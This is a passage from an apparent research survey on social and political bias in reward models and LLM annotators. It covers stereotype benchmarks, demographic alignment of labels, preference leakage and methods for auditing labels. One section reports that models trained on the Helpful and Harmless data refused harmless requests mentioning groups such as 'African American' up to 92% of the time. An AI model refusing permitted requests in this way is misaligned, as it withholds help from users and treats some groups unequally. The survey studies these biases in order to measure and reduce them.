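Reward models can also favour opinions about social groups. Yang tested seven reward models for this with BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes. In one scene, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Without further information the correct answer is "unknown", but another version adds that the Christian confessed. Beaver and DeBERTa tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while the two Pythia models tended to choose "unknown". UltraRM was among the most accurate. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women.

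Yang also used StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation of a short text. UltraRM preferred the stereotyped continuation for every type of group tested. This is compatible with the BBQ result. A BBQ question has a correct answer that a capable model can work out, but both relevant continuations in StereoSet fit the text, so a model may rely on stereotypes only when nothing else decides the choice.

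Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that an overall score on StereoSet can hide biases in opposite directions. Skywork-8B, a popular open reward model, preferred the stereotype to the anti-stereotype in 51% of pairs, which looks neutral. But the figure was 64% for pairs about gender and 58% for professions, compared with 43% for race and 40% for religion. The religion figure is imprecise because it comes from only 78 pairs.

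Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 16 dedicated reward models, and 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes. Twelve also favoured stereotypes about professions, and none significantly favoured the anti-stereotype in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. Models that ranked higher on RewardBench, the standard test of accuracy, avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often but were no better at avoiding gender stereotypes.

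A model's measured gender bias can depend on the test. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in WinoGender, where sentences about people in various occupations differ only in the pronoun. But on StereoSet, it chose the gender stereotype 67% of the time.

Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a model to choose irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, it chose the relevant sentence in 87% of pairs, so these results depend heavily on how the task is worded.

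### LLM annotators on contentious texts

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs labelling single texts did not consistently agree with one demographic group more than another. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether social media posts and Wikipedia comments were toxic, how offensive Reddit comments were, and how polite work emails were. The researchers then estimated how an annotator's gender, race and education affected the chance that a model agreed with that annotator's label.

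On the study's scale, 0.5 means that belonging to a group makes no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, and whether they fell above or below 0.5 varied by dataset. The models agreed more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but less about the toxicity of social media posts. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted how much the models agreed with them far better than demographics did.

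This result and the consistent order of groups in Yang's study can both be true, because a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between groups. If every reward model were 0.01 closer to one group than to another, the order would be consistent but the difference would hardly matter. Brown and colleagues measured the gaps and found that they were small.

The studies also cover different attributes. Yang found that the order of groups was most consistent for income, party and age, none of which Brown and colleagues tested. For education and ethnicity, which both studies cover, the groups that came first often differed between Yang's reward models. The material also matters, because people's answers to political survey questions probably differ more between groups than their ratings of an email's politeness.

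The null result is less reassuring for a developer with a single dataset. Averaging across datasets cancels out a tilt that changes direction between them, but a model trained on one dataset learns that dataset's tilt. Combining several LLM annotators might not remove it, because the three models' labels generally tilted towards the same groups within each dataset.

### Is there a default annotator?

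Other researchers have concluded that LLMs' labels do lean towards those of White annotators. An early study, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024), compared labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people's ratings on a five-point scale. For offensiveness, the models' ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' ratings. For politeness, the difference was 0.14 to 0.15 points. Gender made no significant difference, and demographics explained little of the overall variation.

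*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. It compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with each demographic group's ratings, using the same alignment formula as Yang. With no group named in the prompt, nearly all the models were closer to White than to Black annotators, and they were closest to college-educated annotators. Alignment with men and alignment with women differed by less than 0.01.

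For instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use to label data, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047. This is equivalent to a shift of about 0.19 points on a five-point rating scale, close to what Schäfer and colleagues found. The gap shrank when the researchers matched the number of annotators in each group, so part of it was a statistical artefact.

These results fit those of Brown and colleagues better than the conclusions suggest, because all three studies used POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings by Americans of known backgrounds. On POPQUORN, Brown and colleagues also found more agreement with White annotators. The opposite result came from a different dataset with different annotators. Only one of the three tasks in Occhipinti and colleagues' study, rating intimacy, used other data, and it showed the same gap by race. There is therefore good evidence that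 language models agree more with White annotators by default on POPQUORN, but it is uncertain whether they do on other material.

### Does it help to name a group in the prompt?

A developer who wants labels that reflect a particular group's opinions could tell the model to answer as a member of that group. This is called sociodemographic prompting, and so far it has worked poorly.

Yang tested three kinds of prompt on reward models: a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as that person, and a survey question about the person's background with its answer. The effects were small, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the added text. On StereoSet, the prompts made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to reward stereotypes and DeBERTa less likely. Reward models are not trained to play a role, so an LLM annotator might respond better to these prompts.

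The first results for LLMs were also discouraging. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, gave Solar, an open model with about 10 billion parameters, the background of each human annotator and had it label the same posts. They then compared the labels from annotators with and without a given attribute, for posts aimed at different targets. People's labels differed significantly in 46% of these comparisons, and Solar's in only 3.3%. In the 36 cases where both differed, the strength and direction of Solar's bias barely correlated with people's (−0.1).

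Averages reported by Occhipinti and colleagues also suggest that prompting has little effect on instruction-tuned models. Naming a group in the prompt improved alignment for five of the 12 models they tested, worsened it for five and left two unchanged. But the effect varied by group. Alignment improved for White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, and worsened for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees.

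The match worsened most for Black annotators. Telling a model to answer as a Black person moved its ratings further from Black annotators' ratings, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, the gap on offensiveness grew by 0.087, or about a third of a point on the five-point scale.

The table shows why, using average offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models reproduced each group's views, the two columns would match.

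| Group named in the prompt | How the group's ratings differ from the human average | How naming the group changes the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than the average annotator did, but the models exaggerated the difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models rated comments as more offensive when answering as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype about the group.

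Naming a group in the prompt can bring a model's politeness ratings closer to that group's without capturing how the group differs from the average. When no group was named, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did, at 0.38 against 0.58. Naming a group usually raised the ratings, which brought them closer to people's whichever group it was. But only five of the 11 group descriptions moved the ratings in the direction in which that group differed from the average.

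Some of these shifts may come from adding any personal description at all. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with placebo descriptions that gave details such as a person's height, star sign and house number. The placebos sometimes changed the labels more than demographic details did, although no particular detail had a consistent effect.

Instruction tuning seems to contribute to the uneven results. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 models before and after this training. Before it, telling a model which group to represent improved alignment for every group. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but they gained no more from being told the group than smaller ones did.

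### Political bias in reward models

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence of political bias. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length. Three open reward models, including UltraRM, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

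The gap was largest for UltraRM, the largest of the three reward models. The GPT-4 labels in its training data could have contributed to the bias, but the other two models were trained on other data and leaned the same way.

The bias was strongest on topics such as climate change, while on taxation the reward models preferred right-leaning statements. Higher scores for left-leaning statements on climate change may partly reflect accuracy, if those statements were closer to the scientific consensus. The statements are also an imperfect test of preference labels, because GPT-3.5 may have written better arguments for one side, and the reward models scored isolated statements instead of answers to a user.

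Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the open Pythia model and four datasets of facts, after removing the little political content they found in the datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher. Differences in word choice between true and false statements explained the result for only one dataset. The base models may be responsible for some of the remaining bias, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests.

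These findings may not apply to LLM annotators, which have been tested for political bias mainly in other ways. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared votes predicted by LLMs with real votes in parliament. The models were left-leaning or centrist, and were biased against right-wing conservative parties. A model that votes this way might also prefer left-leaning responses, but it could still judge an argument on its merits.

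Tests that ask a model for its opinions can also mislead because the model may adapt its answers to the person who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested this by adding introductions such as "As a conservative Republican" to survey questions. In preference data, a user's prompt can reveal similar information, so a model annotator might favour the response that fits the user's apparent politics.

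LLM judges can tell left-leaning responses from right-leaning ones, but they may misplace the centre. For *PoliticsBench* (2026), Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated three control responses on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. On average, they gave the left-leaning response 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. Either the balanced response leaned slightly left or the judges placed the centre too far to the right. With only one balanced response, the test can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show which response the judges would have preferred.

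### Politicians, countries and companies

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested whether a name alone changes a label. They asked 16 open-weight models to classify sentences about named entities. In one sentence, a country's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification". This shows that the country is not credible, so the label should be the same for Sweden and Algeria. The audit covered 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, with 12 tasks in English, Russian and Chinese. None of the tasks involved choosing between two responses.

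For each sentence, the researchers measured how favourable a model's label was with a given name (s), and compared it with the results for all other names of the same kind:

δ = (s − average over all names) / standard deviation over all names

They then averaged δ over about 1,000 sentences per task. Politicians from the left and centre averaged 0.040, and those from the right and far right averaged −0.052. Women averaged 0.075, compared with −0.019 for men. Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277, compared with −0.053 for the Global South, and Western companies also scored higher than companies from the Global South.

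Dividing by the standard deviation makes tasks comparable, but it hides how much the names matter. The scores could look the same whether changing the name moved a model's probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point or by 20 points. The audit therefore gives good evidence of the direction of the bias, but not of how many labels it would change.

The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Far-right politicians scored slightly above the others on leadership, although they did worse overall. Israel had a positive average on three tasks but a score of −0.427 on whether a country had broken international law. Prompts in Russian and Chinese produced smaller biases than prompts in English, but in the same direction. Elbouanani and colleagues also found smaller biases in instruction-tuned models than in base models, and larger ones in bigger models.

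A newer commercial model was less sensitive to country names in a task closer to preference labelling. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of responses about international conflicts and scored how differently they treated the countries. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. However, the model was asked to detect bias, which may have made it more careful than if it had simply been asked to pick the better response.

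## Where do the biases come from?

An LLM annotator's bias can come from its pretraining, its later training or the instructions in its prompt. Experiments show that all three affect what judges or reward models prefer, but most of these experiments measured preferences for certain values or writing styles, not societal bias. The choice of responses to be labelled can also bias the data, even if the annotator has no bias. The closest experiment on this used human-labelled data, so the effect on LLM-labelled data is an inference.

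### Values inherited from pretraining

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Reward models and LLM annotators both start from a pretrained model, so they may carry associations from that text before anyone trains or prompts them to judge.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring answers without having to guess them in advance.

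The researchers compared the models on 54 versions of the question, using lists of words that psychologists had compiled. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. The ten highest-scoring answers of both groups still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 against 2.3 for the Llama-based models and 5 against 0 for the Gemma-based models.

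The researchers then looked for the same difference in the underlying language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, by comparing the probabilities each assigned to these words. They found it in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so the difference existed before any preference training.

A second check used the idea behind DPO, that the ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word's score is

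½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A high score means Llama favours the word more than Gemma does. The factor ½(p + q) stops words from dominating the results if neither model would use them. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs on a different dataset, more data left smaller gaps, but removing most of the difference took about 100,000 pairs, more than the 61,000 in a common version of UltraFeedback. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still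 differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

These results come from reward models and one-word answers. A prompted annotator doesn't go through the reward-model training that weakened the inherited preference, but it also has instructions to follow, so the effect on its labels could be larger or smaller.

A preference for communion could produce a societal bias if responses for different groups differ in how communal they are, as the messages in Pauli and colleagues' study did. An annotator that favoured communion might rate the messages to women higher because they were warmer, whatever their quality. The study of reward models did not test this.

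### Does later training replace these tendencies?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model three times on each dataset and measured 32 cognitive biases. Most concern faulty reasoning, such as reacting to how a choice is worded, but the set also includes stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

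Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. A silhouette score measures how clearly items fall into groups, up to a maximum of 1. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining therefore mattered more, though even the pretraining groups were loose. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

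Instruction tuning still mattered, because some biases hardly appeared without it. One test measured whether a believable conclusion affects how a model assesses a valid argument. T5 scored −0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction-tuning data between the models, most versions of each model kept the direction of the bias. Pretraining may therefore create a tendency that becomes visible only after instruction tuning. The study did not test any of the models as judges.

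### Learning to judge from a stronger model

Developers often train a small open model to judge by giving it examples from a stronger model, called the teacher. The small model can acquire the teacher's preferences along with its skill. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "teacher preference bias" for the small model's tendency to favour the teacher's responses.

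They trained Mistral 7B on either GPT-4's or GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments of the same response pairs. Each judgment consisted of a label and written feedback. Each test pair contained a deliberately flawed response by GPT-4 and a better response from another model, so a judge that favoured GPT-4's writing would often be wrong. The table shows the share of these pairs that each judge labelled correctly.

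| Training dataset | Examples used | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | All | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| AutoJ-pairwise | Only those with the same label from both teachers | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection | Only those with the same label from both teachers | 32.0% | 24.7% |

The judges that learned from GPT-4 were more biased in every comparison. But they were up to 5 percentage points more accurate on two ordinary benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have chosen the more biased judge.

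The gap remained when both teachers had given the same labels and only their written feedback differed, which is good evidence that feedback can pass on a preference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the labels contribute too, but their results are mixed. Removing the cases where the teachers' labels differed narrowed the gap from 8.7 to 5.0 points on one dataset but widened it from 6.1 to 7.3 on the other.

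All of the judges, including those that had learned from GPT-3.5, were wrong far more often than chance. GPT-4's flawed responses must therefore have had some general appeal, and the choice of teacher explains only part of the errors. The appeal may have been vivid writing and depth of knowledge. In one example from the paper, a judge trained by GPT-4 rewarded these qualities in an off-topic response, and GPT-4's feedback in the training data had emphasised similar ones.

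The same process could pass on a teacher's bias against a dialect or a group, but this experiment did not measure that. In JudgeBiasBench, the models trained to judge had somewhat higher rates for gender and race, but this is only weak support because those models were also small.

### Favouring models related to the annotator

An annotator can also favour responses from a different model that was trained on data generated by the annotator or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) identifies three cases in which this can happen: the annotator generated the data itself, the annotator and the model that generated the data belong to the same model family, or one of them was trained from the other or on its outputs.

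Their main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each wrote answers to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Each of the three large models then compared the answers of these "students". The measure compares the win rates that two judges, A and B, give to the same students:

leakage score = ½ × [(W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B]

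W_AA is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and M_A is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The terms for B work the same way. Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge's student 40%. Both averages are 50%, so the leakage score is 20%.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 38% if both judges were equally biased. The researchers then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data.

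| Relationship between the judge and the author of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

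The score was also high for the pair Llama and Gemini (16.4%), but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score of zero does not prove that both judges are neutral. If both favour responses with the same features, they will favour the same student, and the measure will not detect this shared bias.

The score also can't show which judge is right, so the researchers used human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when that response was the worse of the two than when it was the better.

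The judges didn't seem to recognise their students, since they did about as well as chance when asked to identify them. But a small classifier could tell 82.4% of the time which of the three students had written an answer, so the answers did have distinctive features. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The same model rewrote all the answers, which probably made them more alike in other ways too, so style and formatting may not account for the whole drop.

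Training on labels alone had a smaller effect. The leakage score was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between existing responses and the students learned from those choices through DPO. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a judge's preference does not necessarily reach the student, but *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that labels alone can transmit a trait.

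In preference data, this bias matters most when responses come from several models and only some are related to the annotator. In the LLM-jp project, one model wrote all the responses, so they all had the same relationship to the annotator. The annotator could still have favoured whichever response was most like its own writing.

Preference leakage could therefore contribute to bias against dialects. An annotator that writes in standard English and favours responses like its own may mark down responses in African American English (AAE). Li, Sun and colleagues did not test dialects, so this too is an inference.

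### When the instructions change the labels

An annotator's labels also depend on its rubric, the written criteria in its prompt. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) found that edits to a rubric could change a judge's preferences without affecting its benchmark scores. The edits looked like natural improvements and kept the original criteria. On a different set of data (the target domain), they shifted the judge's preferences in a consistent direction and reduced its accuracy by up to 27.9% on harmlessness and up to 9.5% on helpfulness.

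The paper calls this "rubric-induced preference drift". It is a reliability problem for any developer who checks a revised labelling prompt by rerunning a standard benchmark, because the benchmark may contain few examples like the data the annotator will label. A better check would also compare the old and new rubrics on labelled pairs from that data.

The published figures concern helpfulness and harmlessness, not social groups, but a revised rubric could plausibly introduce a societal bias in the same way. For example, asking for "professional" language to discourage rudeness might also lead the annotator to reject more responses in African American English.

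A judge can also react too little to its instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B decide whether answers about health met a criterion. They then reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts changed for answers written by Gemma, and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. In a separate test, they kept the criterion and replaced an answer designed to meet it with one designed to violate it. The verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 cases.

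A classifier that read only the criteria could also predict the verdicts better than chance, but this may be because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The reversal tests are stronger evidence that the judge often ignored the content of the answer or the criterion. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the test answers, so some of the failures may be its mistakes, although the researchers checked its work. Stronger annotators may follow instructions much better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small annotator applies the criteria in its prompt.

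### Correlations in the response pool

A dataset can penalise a group's language even if every label is correct. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response in AAE and one in standard English, and most of the AAE responses come from a model that makes many factual errors. An annotator that judges only the facts might correctly reject the AAE response in 800 of these pairs.

A reward model trained on the 1,000 pairs could then predict 80% of the labels from dialect alone. If it used only dialect, it would score AAE about 1.4 points lower than standard English under the Bradley-Terry model, because σ(1.4) is about 0.8. A reward model that recognised every factual error would not need this penalty. But dialect is usually easier to detect than a factual error, so a real reward model would probably learn some of the penalty.

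The bias here comes from which responses the developers collected. A counterfactual test of the annotator would not detect it, because changing the dialect of a response would not change its label. The risk is greatest when a group's language is rare in the data, because a few poor responses can make up most of the examples in that language. Mire and colleagues found that AAE is rare in the public preference datasets used to train the reward models they tested.

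Such correlations are especially likely when a large model's response is always preferred to a much smaller model's, as in the pairs used in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. If the smaller model writes about a group more often, or imitates its dialect more, that group or dialect will appear more often in the rejected responses, even though no annotator expressed a preference.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) provides the closest experimental evidence. It examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose the better response. Models trained on this data often refused harmless requests that mentioned a social group, but the rate depended on the term used. One model refused 92% of harmless requests containing "African American" and 88% of those with "hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". Words like "young" and "older" appeared more often in positive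 contexts in the helpfulness part of the dataset.

Training on a filtered version of the dataset reduced refusals for almost all the identity terms, which supports the view that the content of the data caused the association. However, the study measured refusals rather than preferences between responses, and filtering can change more than one feature of a dataset. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that a model's sensitivity to demographic terms is still difficult to separate from the effects of dataset composition.

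Kumar and colleagues found that reward models' reactions to identity statements depended on the training data, which also fits this explanation. Differences between the response pools could have caused this, but so could differences in how people labelled the responses.

A correlation can also spread from one dataset to another. If developers train an annotator on data in which AAE appears mainly in rejected responses, the annotator may learn to penalise AAE and then penalise it in the next dataset it labels, even if the AAE responses there are as good as the others. None of these studies followed a bias through both steps.

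### What happens inside a biased judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. They asked seven judges to score single answers from 1 to 10, then added cues such as citations, claims about earlier reviewers or notes about the author. For three open judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, they also recorded the activations just before the judge gave its score.

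They selected cases in which a cue had changed the score by at least two points and calculated the average direction in which the activations had moved. To test whether this direction affected the score, they changed the activations directly:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction associated with the cue, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue lowered the scores of answers that had no cue. Subtracting it from answers with the cue returned their scores close to the original level. A random change of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

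Each kind of cue had its own direction, but the directions overlapped. Using the direction for a different cue had about 40–50% of the effect of using the right one. The directions also helped predict errors on three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find them. Given one answer that would lose at least a point because of a cue and one that would not, the prediction ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

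This is experimental evidence that the directions can cause biased scores, though Xu and colleagues caution that judges may normally produce the bias in other ways too. The experiment doesn't show whether a direction came from pretraining or later training, because the researchers did not track how it developed. They also tested scores for single answers, not choices between two responses.

The study's identity cue is weak evidence of bias against social groups. The cue was a note calling the answer's author either "a known extremist" or "an LGBTQ+ advocate". With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the extremist note lowered the average score by 0.94 points. The advocate note lowered it by 0.19 points, and by about 0.5 on two benchmarks about social situations. The study had no neutral note for comparison, and a note saying that most reviewers had liked the answer also lowered the score, by 0.46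 points. The judge may simply have marked answers down for having an irrelevant note attached.

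## How can an audit find biases nobody has named?

A counterfactual test can only check for a bias the auditor already suspects. To find others, an auditor can have a language model propose rules that might explain the labels, then count how many labels each rule predicts. These audits have mostly found stylistic preferences, such as a preference for lists, and they easily miss rare content about social groups. Most have examined human labels or reward models rather than LLM annotators.

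### From labels back to principles

In constitutional AI, a language model labels responses by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They start with the labels and search for a short constitution c that would lead a model M to give the same labels again:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where c has at most n principles

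Here p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that M gives when it follows c. The search has five steps:

1. An LLM reads a single pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It answers two different prompts for each pair, and each prompt asks for several principles.
2. A second model converts every principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones.
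3. The program picks one principle at random from each group, which removes near-duplicates.
4. An LLM applies each remaining principle to every pair. It answers that the principle favours the first response, favours the second, or is not relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, along with any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top few.

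Two measures describe how well a principle fits. Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the principle favours one response. Accuracy is the share of those relevant pairs in which the label also marks that response as better.

Suppose an auditor tests the principle "select the response with a numbered list" on ten pairs. A dash means that both responses have a list or neither does.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
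|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response with the list | A | – | B | – | – | A | – | – | B | – |
| Response labelled better | A | B | B | A | B | B | A | A | B | A |

The principle applies to four of the ten pairs, so its relevance is 40%. It predicts the label correctly in pairs 1, 3 and 9 but not in pair 6, so its accuracy is 75%. Its ranking score is the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones, 3 − 1 = 2. An accuracy of 50% would mean lists made no difference, and a lower accuracy would mean they counted against a response.

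The method can recover preferences that the auditing model doesn't share. Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a sample from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled pairs, so that the worse response counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without any principles, and with 66% when it followed principles extracted from 65 other reversed pairs.

### What the method found in human labels

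To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues ran the first four steps on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and obtained 400 candidate principles. They manually selected the ones that looked problematic and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. They used GPT-4o mini for all the work that required a language model. The table gives the accuracy of six of these principles, with relevance in brackets.

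| Select the response that… | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a numbered list | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| is "overly lengthy" | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| repeats information needlessly | 35.1% (3.0%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| is more formal | 61.9% (5.4%) | 53.4% (16.0%) | 56.8% (6.8%) |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |
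| promotes divisive political views | 39.2% (6.6%) | 52.2% (1.8%) | 50.0% (0.9%) |

Numbered lists had the highest accuracy on all three datasets. On AlpacaEval, however, they were relevant to only 12.2% of the pairs (about 79), so the 73.4% accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. On the other two datasets, length was relevant to nearly every pair but predicted the label only slightly better than chance.

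The wording of a principle can make a preference look worse than it is. People seem to have favoured responses that were "overly lengthy" but rejected responses with redundant information. GPT-4o mini labelled one response as more "overly lengthy" than the other in about 97% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so it was probably just choosing the longer one. Both results could come from wanting more detail and disliking repetition, which are reasonable preferences.

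The political principles come closest to societal bias. PRISM's participants rejected the more divisive response in about 61% of roughly 490 relevant pairs, while Chatbot Arena's users showed no clear preference across about 90 pairs. AlpacaEval had six relevant pairs, too few to draw any conclusion.

People labelled all three datasets, so these results don't describe the preferences of LLM annotators. The same procedure works unchanged on LLM labels because it uses only the responses and the label.

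### Why rare identity content is easily missed

Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of bias concerning gender or minorities. They attribute this to limited data and their focus on principles that apply broadly, and note that social biases often affect only a small part of a dataset.

The procedure can lose such a bias at several points. Suppose an annotator penalises statements of identity, and in 20 of 1,000 sampled pairs (2%), one response contains such a statement. The LLM in the first step processes one pair at a time. The two responses usually also differ in length, structure and tone, so it may propose a principle about one of those differences. If it does propose "select the response that does not mention race", the clustering may group this with "avoid personal remarks", and the random draw may keep only the second. The default 10% threshold would then remove whichever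 principle was kept.

The bias-detection study did not apply that threshold, and even 20 pairs would be weak evidence. If the statement had no effect, the annotator would still reject the response containing it in 16 or more of 20 pairs about 0.6% of the time. Such a result seems convincing for a single test, but if the auditor tested 400 principles that had no effect on the annotator, each with 20 relevant pairs, about two would reach at least 16 rejections by chance. The auditor would need fresh data to distinguish these chance results from real biases.

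Findeis and colleagues recommend using more data, generating more principles per pair, and examining principles that predict well on small subsets. An auditor can also run the whole procedure only on pairs that mention a social group. If all the pairs in the example contained an identity statement, the principle would be relevant to 100% of them instead of 2%, and the LLM would have many more chances to propose it. The auditor would have to choose the groups in advance but would not have to specify the form of the bias. Findeis and colleagues show that subsets can differ from the whole dataset. Thirty pairs from PRISM participants born in one region produced principles favouring concise answers, although PRISM's labels as a whole favoured longer ones.

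### Human and LLM labels on the same pairs

To find out whether an LLM annotator has different preferences from people, an auditor can compare their labels on the same responses. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a toolkit that does this. It can use principles discovered by Inverse Constitutional AI, but most of the published results use a fixed list of traits compiled from earlier research. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which response in each pair has more of a trait, and the toolkit compares these decisions with the preference labels. The main measure is

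strength = κ × relevance

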